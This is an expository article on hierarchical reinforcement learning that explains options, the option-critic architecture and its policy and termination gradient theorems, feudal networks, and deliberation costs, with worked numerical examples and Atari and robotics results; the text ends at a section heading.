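# Option-critic and feudal hierarchical reinforcement learning: learning state and temporal abstractions with neural networks

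## Reinforcement learning, options and the two kinds of abstraction

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which an agent learns how to act from a numerical reward, by trying actions and observing what follows. In the standard version, the agent chooses one action at every time step. For example, a program playing a video game picks a joystick position, and a robot controller picks the torques at its joints. Hierarchical reinforcement learning adds a slower level of decision. An upper level chooses a skill or a goal, a lower level spends many time steps carrying it out, and then the upper level chooses again. The hard part is obtaining the skills. *The Option-Critic Architecture* (Bacon, Harb and Precup, 2016) and *FeUdal Networks for Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning* (Vezhnevets, Osindero and colleagues, 2017) introduced the two main designs in which neural networks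 learn both levels from the task's reward. Both extend theory from the 1990s, which itself extends the standard one-level model.

### The one-level model

The standard model in reinforcement learning is the Markov decision process, which has a set of states, a set of actions, a reward function and a rule for how states change. At each step the agent observes the state s and takes an action a. The environment then gives a reward and moves to a new state s′, with probabilities that depend only on s and a. The process is called "Markov" because, given s and a, these probabilities don't depend on anything that happened before s.

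Sutton, Precup and Singh (1999), in *Between MDPs and semi-MDPs*, used the four-rooms grid, a small example that later work often reuses. Walls divide a grid of cells into four rooms connected by single-cell doorways. The state is the cell the agent is in, and the actions are up, down, left and right. The agent moves in the chosen direction two times in three, and otherwise in one of the other three directions. It receives a reward of 1 for reaching the goal cell and 0 for everything else.

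A policy, written π(a | s), gives the probability of each action in each state. The agent's aim is a policy with a high return, which is the sum of future rewards r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …. The discount factor γ, a number between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less. At γ = 0.99, a reward delayed by 100 steps keeps about 37% of its weight. At γ = 0.9, it keeps practically none, so γ determines how far ahead the agent effectively looks.

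The value function V(s) is the return that a policy earns on average from state s. The action value Q(s, a) is the same average when the agent takes action a first and follows the policy afterwards. Their difference, Q(s, a) − V(s), is the advantage of a. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) has a chess version: V scores a position under a player's fixed way of playing, Q scores the position together with the move about to come, and the advantage is what that move gains over the player's habit. (For a player who already makes the best available move every time, V equals the value of that move, and no move has an advantage above zero.)

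Values satisfy a recursion called the Bellman equation, in which V(s) is the average of r + γV(s′), the next reward plus the discounted value of the next state. An agent can therefore improve its estimate for one cell using its estimate for a neighboring cell, without waiting for the episode to end.

Klissarov, Bagaria and colleagues (2025), in *Discovering Temporal Structure*, a long overview of hierarchical methods, divide the standard learning algorithms into two families. Value-based methods such as Q-learning estimate Q and then take the action with the highest estimate. Policy gradient methods give the policy adjustable parameters θ and move them in the direction that raises the expected return. The policy gradient theorem supplies that direction:

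Σₛ μ(s) Σₐ ∂π(a | s)/∂θ · Q(s, a)

Here μ(s) measures how often the policy visits s, with later visits discounted. The update pushes up the probability of each action in proportion to that action's value. Since the probabilities in a state must sum to one, replacing Q with the advantage leaves the gradient unchanged. In this form, the update makes actions more likely if their value is above the policy's average in that state and less likely if it is below.

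A table can store one number for each cell of the grid, but a video game has too many possible screens for that, so modern systems use a neural network as a function approximator. The network is a formula with many adjustable weights that takes an observation as input and outputs action probabilities or value estimates. When training adjusts the weights for one screen, the output for similar screens also changes. This helps the agent handle screens it has never seen, but it also means that learning about one situation can degrade what the network had learned about another.

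### Options

Everything so far happens one step at a time. Sutton and colleagues wanted the smallest addition to this model that would let it represent a course of action lasting many steps. Their answer was the option, a skill with three parts:

- an initiation set, the states in which the agent may start the option;
- an intra-option policy, which picks primitive actions (the ordinary one-step kind) while the option runs;
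- a termination function β, which gives for each state the probability that the option stops there.

In an example from Sutton and colleagues, an option for opening a door has a policy for reaching, grasping and turning the knob, stops when the door is open, and can start only where there is a door. For the four-rooms grid, they wrote eight options by hand, two per room, each leading to one of the room's two doorways. Each option can start anywhere in its room or in the room's other doorway. It follows a shortest path to its target, and its β is 0 inside the room and 1 outside. A primitive action is also an option, one that always stops after one step. A single upper-level policy, the policy over options, can therefore choose among both skills and primitive actions.

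Agents usually run options by call-and-return, much as a program calls a subroutine. The policy over options picks an option that may start in the current state, and the intra-option policy then picks every primitive action until the option stops. In each new state, the option stops with probability β, and if it does, the policy over options picks again. The policy over options cannot interrupt an option before then, even if the option has started to look like a mistake.

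In a Markov decision process every decision takes one step, but under call-and-return each of the upper level's decisions lasts a random number of steps. A model that allows this is called a semi-Markov decision process, and Sutton and colleagues proved that any Markov decision process with a fixed set of options, each run to termination, is one. A semi-Markov decision process requires, for every state and choice, an expected reward and a joint probability distribution over where the choice ends and how long it takes. The starting state and the option are enough to determine both, because the underlying process is Markov and an option's behaviour depends on nothing that happened before the option began.

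The process is semi-Markov rather than Markov because, in the middle of an option, the agent's next move depends on the option it is following as well as its cell. Two agents in the same cell may move differently if one is heading for the north doorway and the other for the east doorway.

The Bellman equation carries over with one change. If option o, started in s, lasts k steps and ends in s′, then Q(s, o) is the average of

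r₁ + γr₂ + … + γᵏ⁻¹rₖ + γᵏV(s′)

and the value at the far end shrinks by γᵏ where a primitive action would shrink it by γ. Suppose an agent in the grid stands six steps from the east doorway, which has a value of 0.9, and there is no reward on the way. At γ = 0.99, the setting that Bacon and colleagues used in this grid, starting the option that leads there is worth 0.99⁶ × 0.9, or about 0.847. A south doorway worth slightly less, 0.89, but only two steps away comes to 0.872, so the agent should go south. If the policy over options tossed a coin between the two, the cell would have a value of about 0.860 and the south option an advantage of about 0.012. Slips make the duration vary, and the equation averages over that as well: if half the runs to the east doorway took six steps and half took eight, the east option would be worth about 0.839.

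Sutton and colleagues showed that options speed up planning, where the agent already knows how the grid works and only has to compute values. They started with the correct value at the goal, which was one of the doorways, and zero everywhere else, then applied the Bellman equation to every cell in repeated sweeps. Correct values spread by one cell per sweep with primitive actions, but room by room with the doorway options, so that every cell had an accurate value after two sweeps.

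Then they put the goal in the middle of a room. The doorway options alone could not solve this task because none of them ended there. When the agent also had the primitive actions, values spread slowly from the goal for two sweeps until they reached a doorway, then spread room by room as before. How much the options helped depended on how well their designer had guessed where the agent would need to go.

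### State abstraction and temporal abstraction

The doorway options simplify time but leave the description of the grid unchanged. This distinction is easy to overlook because in practice hierarchical systems often simplify both at once.

State abstraction maps each full state to a less detailed description. Abel (2020), in *A Theory of Abstraction in Reinforcement Learning*, illustrates it with a wide corridor that has its exit at the far end. A corridor N cells wide and M cells long has N × M states, but the agent's position across the corridor doesn't affect what it should do, so the abstraction can keep only the position along the corridor, which leaves M states. Temporal abstraction treats a course of action that lasts many time steps as a single decision.

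The four-rooms grid can have either kind of abstraction without the other. Replacing the cell with the name of its room gives state abstraction alone. The agent still chooses up, down, left or right at every step, but it has to use the same action probabilities everywhere in the room, so it can no longer steer towards a doorway. This state abstraction is a bad one because it removes information the agent needs. If each cell also had a lamp that flickered at random, dropping the lamp from the description would do no harm. The agent has temporal abstraction alone if it still sees the exact cell and is given the doorway options. An even cruder form of temporal abstraction is standard in work on Atari video games, where, as Vezhnevets and colleagues note, the agent repeats each chosen action for several steps, usually four.

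State abstractions and options also come with different guarantees. When a state abstraction merges several cells, what happens next can depend on which of them the agent is in. A model of the merged cell has to average over them with some chosen weights, as Abel explains, and a plan that looks good in the averaged model may earn less in the real grid. A plan made of options, by contrast, earns the value that the planner computed for it if the model of each option is correct, though Sutton and colleagues add that this may be less than the best that primitive actions could achieve.

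### Feudal reinforcement learning

*Feudal Reinforcement Learning* (Dayan and Hinton, 1993) had already described a hierarchy that uses both abstractions together. It was tested on a maze of 32 by 32 squares with a goal in an unknown place. The top level treats the whole maze as one area, and each level below splits every area into quarters, down to single squares. Each area above the lowest level has a manager. A manager in the middle of the hierarchy can give one of five commands: go to the neighbouring area to the north, south, east or west, or search for the goal inside the present one. The command specifies what to achieve but not how. It becomes part of the state for the level below, which picks a finer command, and so on until the lowest level makes a move. Control returns to a manager only when the agent has entered a different area at that manager's scale.

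The scheme follows two rules, reward hiding and information hiding. Under reward hiding, a manager rewards the level below for carrying out its command, even if the command doesn't serve the manager's own goal, and gives no reward if the level below reaches that goal while disobeying. Lower levels can therefore learn to move around the maze before the system has ever reached the goal. Under information hiding, each manager observes the maze only at the scale of its own choices. It has no access to how the level below carries out a command, and the level below has no access to the orders the manager itself received.

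The feudal system was slower than ordinary Q-learning at first, because it wasted many low-level moves while learning which commands were possible. After that it learned to find the goal much faster, and a similar pattern appeared when Dayan and Hinton moved the goal. They had made little effort to tune either system, so the size of the gap means little. They also acknowledged two drawbacks. A sub-manager has to learn to satisfy every command it might receive, including useless ones. And a high-level manager knows which large area the agent is in but not its exact position, so its problem is no longer Markov and in bad cases can be unsolvable.

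### Separate skills or one lower level that follows goals

Dayan and Hinton observed that a manager can control the level below either by choosing which sub-manager acts or by setting tasks for a single sub-manager. They studied task-setting, which neural feudal networks also use, while option-critic chooses among options.

Option-critic learns a fixed number of separate skills, called options. The designer chooses the number, for example four or eight. Each option has its own intra-option policy and termination function, and can start in any state. Bacon and colleagues train all of it on the task reward, without subgoals or additional rewards. The upper level only chooses an option from a list, and training determines what each option does.

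A feudal network has one lower level, the Worker, whose behaviour depends on a goal set by the upper level, the Manager. The goal is a list of numbers that specifies a direction of change in the Manager's learned description of the state. The Worker receives an intrinsic reward, which the agent computes for itself, for moving in that direction. Vezhnevets and colleagues relaxed the 1993 rule of reward hiding by letting the Worker receive the task reward as well.

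Because the goals vary continuously, the number of possible behaviours has no preset limit. Klissarov and colleagues note that this kind of structure can let a network apply what it learned about one goal to similar goals, which arbitrary option numbers do not allow. But the Manager's choices are useful only to the extent that the Worker can follow them, and at the start of training it cannot.

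## How option-critic learns the policies inside options

When training starts, the options of an option-critic agent are little more than numbered slots with arbitrary action probabilities. The task reward has to turn them into skills, even though it may arrive long after one option has stopped and others have taken over. Bacon and colleagues worked out how a small change to one option's behaviour in one state affects the return of the whole agent, and training makes many such changes in the direction that raises the return. (A companion theorem does the same for the termination functions.)

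### Three values

The semi-Markov version of the Bellman equation values an option from a complete run. Zhang and Whiteson (2019), in *DAC*, note that an agent learning this way gets only one update per run, however long the run was. Option-critic uses a finer set of equations, which go back to Sutton and colleagues and allow an update after every primitive action. They involve three values:

- Q(s, o), the value of an option, is the average return when the agent is in state s with option o running.
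- Q(s, o, a), the value of an action within an option, is the same average when the agent takes action a first.
- U(o, s′), the value upon arrival, is the average return when the agent has just entered s′ with o running and o may or may not stop there.

Each is defined in terms of another:

Q(s, o) = Σₐ πₒ(a | s) Q(s, o, a)

Q(s, o, a) = r(s, a) + γ Σₛ′ P(s′ | s, a) U(o, s′)

U(o, s′) = (1 − βₒ(s′)) Q(s′, o) + βₒ(s′) V(s′)

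The first line averages over the actions the option might take. The second adds the immediate reward to the discounted value of arriving in the next state, s′, where P(s′ | s, a) is the probability that the action leads to s′. The third gives the value of arriving in s′, where either the option continues, which is worth Q(s′, o), or it stops and the policy over options chooses again, which is worth V(s′) on average.

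Suppose an agent in the four-rooms grid is running an option that leads to the east doorway. It steps right into a cell where the option stops with probability 0.1. Continuing the option from there is worth 0.80 and choosing again among the options is worth 0.90, so the value upon arrival is 0.9 × 0.80 + 0.1 × 0.90 = 0.81. The step earns no reward, so with γ = 0.99 and ignoring slips, stepping right within this option is worth 0.99 × 0.81, or about 0.80.

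Predicting the agent's next move requires knowing the option o as well as the cell s. If each pair (s, o) counts as one state, the process becomes a Markov chain again, in which the option usually stays the same from one step to the next. This lets Bacon and colleagues reuse the standard policy gradient argument. They use the enlarged set of states only in the derivation, so the agent never has to build it.

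### The intra-option policy gradient theorem

Let θ stand for the parameters of the intra-option policies. The theorem gives the direction in which to move θ to raise the expected return:

Σₛ Σₒ μ(s, o) Σₐ ∂πₒ(a | s)/∂θ · Q(s, o, a)

The weight μ(s, o) measures how often the agent is in state s while running option o, with later visits discounted, so an option learns only from situations in which the agent runs it. The derivative ∂πₒ(a | s)/∂θ measures how a change in the parameters θ shifts the probability of action a in state s. The last factor, Q(s, o, a), is the value of that action to the whole agent, including rewards that arrive after o ends and other options run.

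The last factor is the main difference between option-critic and methods that give each option a subgoal. An option trained to reach a doorway gets better at reaching the doorway, whether or not that helps with the task. In option-critic, every option is trained to maximise the task's return, so options can specialise only through the situations in which the agent uses them.

The proof closely follows that of the standard policy gradient theorem. Changing θ affects Q(s, o) by changing both the action probabilities in s and the values of whatever comes next. The second effect is the derivative of Q at the next pair, (s′, o′), multiplied by γ and by the probability of moving to that pair. Repeatedly substituting the formula into itself leaves only effects of the first kind, one for every pair the agent might visit, each weighted by the probability of the visit and discounted by how far in the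 future it is. These discounted probabilities add up to μ. With a single option, the result is the standard theorem, so Klissarov and colleagues describe it as a strict generalisation.

The theorem's weight μ discounts later visits, but in practice the agent updates just as strongly late in an episode as early on, which biases the gradient. Bacon and colleagues mention a known correction but advise against it because it needs too much data.

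### One update

An option's policy might have two equally likely actions in some state, worth 1.0 and 0.4. Suppose the policy is a softmax, which has one adjustable number per action, called a logit, and turns the logits into probabilities by exponentiating them and dividing by the total. The option's value in this state is the average, 0.7, so the actions have advantages of +0.3 and −0.3. For a softmax, the expected gradient on each logit is the action's probability times its advantage, which is 0.5 × 0.3 = +0.15 for the better action and −0.15 for the worse one. If both logits start at zero, a step of size 1 raises the better action's probability from 50% to about 57%.

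The agent doesn't observe this average, because it takes only one action at a time. If it multiplies by the raw values, taking the better action changes the two logits by +0.5 and −0.5, while taking the worse action changes them by −0.2 and +0.2, which is the wrong direction. These updates are correct on average but noisy. Subtracting a baseline from the raw values first, here the option's value of 0.7, makes both updates exactly +0.15 and −0.15. With more than two actions, some noise remains, but the baseline still helps. Bacon and colleagues added one for their Atari experiments and reported that it substantially improved the agent's performance.

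The size of the step matters too. The softmax in the four-rooms experiment divided each action's preference by a "temperature" of 0.001. Liu and Jing (2026), in *When Do Options Help?*, calculated that with the original learning rate of 0.25, this multiplies every advantage by 250. The update above would then move the logits by 37.5 in each direction, raising the better action's probability from 50% to practically 100% in a single update. That would be fine if the critic were right, but early in training its values are mostly guesswork.

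### The training loop

The agent has to estimate the values in the theorem while it learns. Option-critic belongs to the family of actor-critic methods, in which one part of the system (the actor) chooses what to do and another (the critic) estimates values. Here the actor consists of the intra-option policies, the termination functions and the policy over options. In its simplest form, with tables for the values, training repeats these steps:

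1. The policy over options picks an option, usually the one with the highest estimated value and occasionally a random one.
2. The option's policy picks an action a, and the environment returns a reward r and a new state s′.
3. The critic moves its estimate of Q(s, o, a) part of the way towards the target r + γU(o, s′), using the best available option's value for V(s′).
4. The actor moves θ along ∂log πₒ(a | s)/∂θ · Q(s, o, a), and also adjusts the termination function.
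5. The option stops with probability βₒ(s′). If it stops, the agent returns to step 1, and otherwise to step 2.

In the earlier example, the target for stepping right was about 0.80. If the critic's estimate were 0.70 and its learning rate were 0.5, it would raise the estimate to 0.75.

The logarithm in step 4 corrects for sampling. The agent takes likely actions more often, so without the logarithm they would get more weight than they have in the theorem's sum. Differentiating the logarithm divides each update by the action's probability, which cancels the extra weight.

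The critic learns faster than the actor. In one experiment, the critic's learning rate was 0.01 and the actor's was 0.001. If an option's policy changed faster than the critic could follow, step 4 would use values that described the option's old behaviour. The theorem doesn't specify how to train the policy over options. Bacon and colleagues used a form of Q-learning, but a policy gradient or a planner could also work.

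### The Atari network

For Atari games, Bacon and colleagues put everything into one neural network. Its input is the last four screen images. Three convolutional layers, which detect patterns in small patches of an image, feed a layer of 512 units, whose output is the latent state, a vector that stands for what is on the screen. Together these layers form the encoder. Three sets of outputs, called heads, all take this vector as input:

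- a softmax for each option, which gives its action probabilities;
- a number between 0 and 1 for each option, which gives its probability of stopping;
- an estimated value for each option, which the policy over options uses to choose.

With eight options and the 18 possible joystick actions, the first head has 144 outputs and the others have eight each. *Learning Options in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Merheb-Harb, 2016) describes the combination as learning state and temporal abstraction at once, since the same training shapes both the encoder and the options.

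The network estimates only Q(s, o), because estimating a separate value for every action inside every option would waste parameters and data. Option-critic uses the target from step 3 in place of Q(s, o, a). The critic trains on stored experience, which it can reuse, while the options' policies train only on the agent's latest step. These policies tended to become deterministic quickly, so Bacon and colleagues penalised policies with too little randomness.

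Recent versions keep most of this design. *Quantum Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning via Variational Quantum Circuits* (2026) describes an implementation that has the same split between fresh and stored experience and trains all the parts together on the sum of their losses. *Opportunity-Cost Option-Critic* (2026) builds on the original value functions and actor updates but changes the cost of switching between options.

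### When the options share weights

The theorem doesn't strictly apply to this network. When its proof differentiates U(o, s′), it treats the termination function and the policy over options as constants, which is valid only if θ affects only the intra-option policies. This is true in a table, where each option's action preferences are separate numbers. In the Atari network, however, θ includes the weights of the encoder, which feeds all three heads. An update that makes one option choose an action more often can therefore also change when options stop and which option the agent picks next, and the theorem has no term for those effects.

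Riemer, Cases and colleagues (2020), in *On the Role of Weight Sharing During Deep Option Learning*, argued that deep networks always violate the assumption in practice. They let θ stand for all the parameters together and differentiated the return again. Write Π for the policy over options and A(s′, o) for the option's advantage, Q(s′, o) − V(s′). Each step from s to s′ with option o running then contributes three terms:

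Σₐ ∂πₒ(a | s)/∂θ · Q(s, o, a)

\+ γ βₒ(s′) Σₒ′ ∂Π(o′ | s′)/∂θ · Q(s′, o′)

− γ ∂βₒ(s′)/∂θ · A(s′, o)

The first term is the original intra-option term, the second trains the policy over options, and the third trains the termination function. The new part of the second term is the factor βₒ(s′), the probability that the running option stops. A state where the option stops 90% of the time gets 45 times the weight of a state where it stops 2% of the time. This weighting makes sense because the agent uses the policy over options only when an option has stopped. Earlier versions trained that policy equally on every state the agent visited.

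The formula wasn't entirely new. The 2020 paper credits Bacon's 2018 doctoral thesis with an almost identical one and work by Kostas, Nota and Thomas with a more general result, but its authors knew of no earlier implementation. They compared the joint gradient with the separate ones, using the asynchronous version of option-critic from *When Waiting is not an Option* (2017) as the baseline. Both agents had eight options. These are the average scores over ten runs after 25 million steps:

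| Game | Separate gradients | Joint gradient |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Alien | 618.8 | 791.4 |
| Amidar | 89.4 | 141.9 |
| Asterix | 1042.0 | 1679.8 |
| Boxing | 32.9 | 90.8 |
| Jamesbond | 29.3 | 317.7 |
| Tennis | −19.9 | −13.1 |
| Tutankham | 0.8 | 128.0 |

The joint gradient did better in all seven games. In theory, the two methods should differ only when options last for a while, and a separate experiment on three maze games fits this. The agents performed about equally during the first 15 million steps, when nothing in training encouraged long options. Their performance diverged as a growing penalty for ending an option made options last longer.

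The comparison with flat agents is less clear. At 10 million steps, the joint-gradient agent beat previously published scores for a flat agent in five of the seven games. It scored lower in Boxing and Tutankham (16.8 against 108.3 in Tutankham), although Riemer and colleagues count only Boxing as a failure in the paper's text. In Tutankham, its options lasted 1,266 steps on average at that point, so it was hardly using the upper level. Riemer and colleagues also acknowledge that the implementations differed.

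### The original experiments

Bacon and colleagues tested option-critic in three settings, from a small grid to video games.

In the four-rooms grid, the goal was in the east doorway for the first 1,000 episodes and then moved to a random cell in the lower right room. Each episode started in a random cell. Averaged over 350 runs, option-critic learned the first task about as fast as two flat agents, an actor-critic and SARSA (a relative of Q-learning), and recovered faster than both after the goal moved. This suggests that the agent reused its skills and only had to learn a new way to combine them.

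Liu and Jing's results weaken that interpretation. They kept the original settings and the goal in the east doorway, and trained an agent with a single option. At the end of training, it needed 306.7 steps on average to reach the goal. When they made it take random actions 10% of the time during the second half of training, it needed only 55.4, about as few as an agent with eight options and no added randomness (56.4). They added no random actions during testing. In this setup, extra options mostly made up for policies that had got stuck on bad actions. The flat actor-critic in the original experiment used the same temperature of 0.001, so it probably had this problem too, which would have made adapting to a new goal especially hard.

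In the second task, Pinball, the agent steers a ball through a maze of irregular obstacles to a target. The state is continuous and consists of the ball's position and velocity. At each step the agent can speed the ball up or slow it down along either axis, for a penalty of 5, or do nothing, for a penalty of 1. Reaching the target gives a reward of 10,000. With two, three or four options, option-critic learned a nearly optimal set within 40 episodes. In the four-option runs, the agent consistently used one option near the target, so some specialisation emerged even though the training did not explicitly require it.

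The third setting was four Atari games: Asterix, Ms. Pacman, Seaquest and Zaxxon. The agent had eight options and used the same settings in every game. Bacon and colleagues compared it with the 2013 version of DQN, a flat agent that combined Q-learning with a neural network, and trained option-critic for the same number of episodes as DQN. Option-critic scored higher in every game except Ms. Pacman. They published learning curves rather than a table of scores, and DQN was already an old baseline, so the result is now mainly of historical interest. It showed that a network could learn options and their policies from pixels without falling behind a flat agent. But the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the options, because DQN also lacked the policy gradient and the penalty on low randomness.

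A version of the Seaquest agent with only two options is easier to interpret. One option specialised in sequences that moved the submarine up and the other in sequences that moved it down.

### More than two levels

*Learning Abstract Options* (Riemer, Liu and Tesauro, 2018) extended the theorem to any number of levels, so that options can choose among shorter options. The top policy picks a long option, the next policy picks a shorter one given that choice, and so on down to the primitive action. An option can stop only when every option below it has stopped, so higher options last at least as long as lower ones. The gradient at each level has the same form as before, with all the options chosen at higher levels added to the state. Each level has its own value estimates.

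In a four-rooms grid where the goal moved every episode, a three-level agent learned faster than a two-level one, and a fourth level added little. In a harder test, the agent started in the basement of a seven-storey building, saw only nearby cells and had to find a goal on the roof. The three-level agent reached it fairly often, though its results varied a lot, while the two-level and flat agents had mostly learned to avoid walls. In the largest test, one network learned 21 Atari games at once. The average reward per episode, clipped to make the games comparable, was 8.43 for a flat agent, 10.56 with two levels and 13.12 with three. The two-level agent had more options in total, so the number of options doesn't explain the three-level agent's higher reward.

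The advantage may depend on having many tasks or one very long task. When Riemer and colleagues trained agents on single Atari games in 2020, a third level did not seem to help, and in Alien the three-level agents performed worse than a flat one.

### Continuous actions and PPO

A robot controller outputs torques, which can take any value in a range, so its policy can't keep one logit per action. The policy can instead output the centre and spread of a bell curve and draw the action from that. The intra-option theorem still applies, since it requires only that the action probabilities change smoothly with θ. *Learnings Options End-to-End for Continuous Action Tasks* (Klissarov, Bacon and colleagues, 2017) combined option-critic with proximal policy optimization (PPO), a policy gradient method that limits how much the action probabilities can change in one round of updates. This limit also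 makes it safer to reuse each batch of experience several times.

Agents with two options learned faster and scored higher than plain PPO on most of the simulated walking and hopping tasks, with 12 runs of a million steps for each task. The difference was clearest when a one-legged robot had to get past slippery blocks, a task that only the agents with options solved. One option did the ordinary hopping, and the agent used both to cross a block. In the standard tasks, the agent used one option only at the start of an episode, to gain speed. This limited use of hierarchy suggests that the standard tasks had little structure for options to exploit.

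The 2017 version still needed its own update rules for the different parts of the hierarchy. Zhang and Whiteson removed the need for these rules by splitting the problem into two ordinary Markov decision processes. In the upper one, the state combines the environment's current state with the previous option, and the action is the next option. In the lower one, the state includes the running option, and the action is primitive. Any standard policy optimisation method can then train both levels on the same experience.

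With four options and PPO, their agent scored far above the original option-critic on four simulated robot tasks. But it did about as well as plain PPO on three of them, and when they replaced PPO with an older method, it scored about the same as option-critic. Most of the improvement therefore came from PPO. The options helped more when the task changed halfway through training. In those tests, the agent clearly beat all the alternatives on three of six pairs of tasks and was among the best on the other three.

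### What the method needs and assumes

Option-critic needs no demonstrations or related tasks to train on first. In principle the designer specifies only the number of options, but in practice the designer also sets the strength of the penalties that keep options random enough and long enough. In some experiments, Bacon and colleagues also penalized the agent slightly for switching options. Klissarov and colleagues listed choosing the number of options as a basic unsolved problem in 2017, because the method does not determine how many a task needs.

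The method also assumes that every option is available in every state, so the policy over options must learn where each one is worth choosing. Bacon and colleagues thought this assumption was perhaps the biggest remaining limitation, and later work replaced it with learned preferences for where to start each option.

Option-critic also assumes that the reward is informative. All the learning comes from differences in Q(s, o, a), and in the four-rooms grid every one of these values is zero until the agent first reaches the goal. Until then, every advantage is zero and no option improves. The 1993 feudal system avoided this problem by rewarding its lower levels for following commands. Option-critic has no such reward, so in a large maze with one distant reward, the agent's options stay arbitrary until it finds that reward.

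## How option-critic learns when an option should end

Option-critic trains an option's termination function with the same values that train its policy. In each state, it makes the option more likely to stop if choosing again is worth more than continuing, and less likely if it is worth less.

### The termination gradient

The derivation starts from the value upon arrival, (1 − βₒ(s′)) Q(s′, o) + βₒ(s′) V(s′). In terms of the running option's advantage, A(s′, o) = Q(s′, o) − V(s′), this is

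U(o, s′) = Q(s′, o) − βₒ(s′) A(s′, o)

so a small increase in β changes U by −A times that increase. Let φ stand for the parameters of the termination functions. Changing φ also affects later decisions to stop, and Q and V depend on those. Bacon and colleagues dealt with this by repeated substitution, as in the intra-option theorem, and arrived at the termination gradient theorem:

− Σₛ′ Σₒ μ(s′, o) ∂βₒ(s′)/∂φ · A(s′, o)

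The weight μ(s′, o) measures how often the agent arrives in s′ with option o still running, with later arrivals discounted. Because of the minus sign, the update makes an option more likely to stop in states where continuing it is worth less than choosing again, and less likely to stop where continuing is worth more.

Suppose continuing is worth 0.8, choosing again is worth 0.9, and the option stops with probability β = 0.5. The value upon arrival is then 0.85, and the advantage of continuing is −0.1. Raising β to 0.6 would increase the value upon arrival to 0.86, so the update raises β.

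Option-critic is slow to learn when an option should end. In the four-rooms grid, each β was a sigmoid, a function that maps one adjustable number to a value between 0 and 1, and started at 0.5. The slope of a sigmoid is β(1 − β), here 0.25, so an update with a learning rate of 1 adds 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.025 to the adjustable number and moves β from 0.5 to about 0.506. The experiment used a learning rate of 0.25, at which β would need about 530 such visits to reach 0.9, even if the values stayed the same. The policies inside the options could settle on an action after a single update.

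Sutton and colleagues had already considered a stricter rule for hand-designed options, under which the agent interrupts an option as soon as Q falls below V. The termination gradient moves β gradually towards that rule.

Bacon and colleagues trained agents with four or eight options in the grid and found that the options were more likely to end near doorways. Designers often pick doorways as subgoals, and the agent was not told about them, so this suggested that the method had found sensible places to choose a new option. But part of the pattern may occur because the agent has to pass through a doorway to change rooms, so β gets more updates there than in a corner.

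### Why options shrink to one step

In the usual version of option-critic, the upper level greedily picks the option with the highest estimated value, so V(s′) is the maximum of Q(s′, o) over all options. The running option's value can't exceed that maximum, so its advantage is zero or negative. As Liu and Jing point out, the update can then raise β but never lower it. If the running option is the best choice, it gets no update. Otherwise, it becomes more likely to stop.

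Errors in the value estimates make this worse. Suppose two options are equally good in some state, but their estimates fluctuate as the network learns. The running option then has about an even chance of looking worse than the other. β rises whenever it looks worse and otherwise stays the same, so over many visits β climbs towards 1 even though the options are equally good. With eight equally good options, β rises more often, because the running option looks best only about one time in eight.

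Some randomness in the upper level's choices helps a little, if V is the true average over those choices. For example, if two options are worth 0.9 and 0.8 and the upper level picks at random 10% of the time, the better option has an advantage of +0.005 and the worse one −0.095. The resulting pressure to lengthen options is 19 times weaker than the pressure to shorten them.

Even with perfect estimates, an agent that maximises only the return has no reason to keep an option running. Klissarov and colleagues note that primitive actions are enough to represent an optimal policy in any Markov decision process. Reconsidering at every step doesn't reduce the return, because the agent can always continue with the same option and the return doesn't account for the effort of deciding. Committing to an option, however, may make the agent miss a better choice.

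The effect was plain in Atari games. Harb, Bacon and colleagues, in *When Waiting is not an Option*, trained agents on four games and found that without a countermeasure the rate of stopping quickly rose to 100%. Each option then lasted one step. Such an agent still has several policies to choose from, but it has lost the temporal abstraction that options were supposed to provide. (Liu and Jing go further and argue that the learned termination function adds nothing to performance in the first place.)

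### A margin, and a price for deciding

Bacon and colleagues had noticed the shrinking in their own Atari experiments and added a small constant to the advantage in the termination update:

A(s′, o) + 0.01

If the best choice is worth 0.9 and the running option 0.895, the advantage is −0.005. Adding the constant 0.01 makes this +0.005, so β falls and the option runs longer. For an option worth 0.8, the result is still negative, at −0.09, so the option becomes more likely to stop. The agent thus learns to keep running an option that is up to 0.01 worse than the best available one. The value 0.01 worked well enough for the Atari results but had no other justification.

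Harb and colleagues drew on bounded rationality, the study of how an agent should decide when its time and computing power are limited. They assumed that following an option takes little computation, because the option's policy already specifies how to act in each state. Choosing an option can take a lot, for example if the agent has to run a simulator or query a large model to predict where each option would lead. On this view, a good set of options lets the agent act well while rarely deliberating.

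They therefore charged the agent a deliberation cost, η, each time an option ends. Longer options spread this cost over more steps. If an option continues with probability κ at every step, its expected discounted duration is 1/(1 − γκ), so the average cost per step is (1 − γκ)η. With γ = 0.99 and η = 0.02, this average is 0.02 for an option that always stops after one step, about 0.0022 when κ = 0.9, and about 0.0004 when κ = 0.99.

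The formal goal was to maximise the return while keeping total deliberation below some limit. Harb and colleagues replaced the limit with a price, which gives the objective

return − η × (expected discounted number of terminations)

Subtracting a penalty η whenever an option stops changes the value upon arrival from Q − βA to Q − β(A + η). The slope in β is now −(A + η), so the termination update uses A + η instead of A. The 2017 margin has the same form, with 0.01 as one possible value of η.

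The price can enter the calculation in two ways. The simpler version adds η only to the termination update and learns the values from the task reward alone, exactly as in 2017. The fuller version also subtracts the cost from the reward, so the values take future deliberation into account. These are the final scores of the simpler version:

| Cost η | Amidar | Asterix | Breakout | Hero |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
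| none | 512 | 1,950 | 395 | 2,625 |
| 0.01 | 535 | 4,700 | 421 | 19,805 |
| 0.02 | 880 | 5,400 | 430 | 20,100 |
| 0.03 | 854 | 3,000 | 363 | 13,490 |

A cost of 0.02 gave the best score in every game, with a very large gain in Hero. At 0.03, three of the four scores fell sharply. The fuller version's results were much more erratic. In Asterix it scored 700 at a cost of 0.01, 8,700 at 0.025 and 2,450 at 0.03, which looks more like chance variation between training runs than an effect of the cost. The cost also did not put option-critic clearly ahead of flat agents. A3C, the flat method that this version of option-critic extends, had published scores of 551.6 in Breakout and 28,765.8 in Hero, higher than any option-critic agent in the comparison. Harb and colleagues caution, however, that A3C's evaluation started from different game positions.

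The options' behaviour is stronger evidence than the scores. In Amidar, the player has to cover a grid of paths while avoiding enemies. Without a deliberation cost, the agent switched options all along its route. With one, it kept each option for long stretches and ended it mostly at certain intersections, where it had to choose a direction.

The main weakness is that someone has to choose η, and the right choice depends on the size of the rewards. An η of 0.01 matters when options differ in value by a few hundredths. If the same game's rewards were 100 times larger, those differences would be too, and the same η would have almost no effect. Harb and colleagues saw this in their results, where the same η lengthened options by different amounts in different games.

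### A cost that depends on the alternatives

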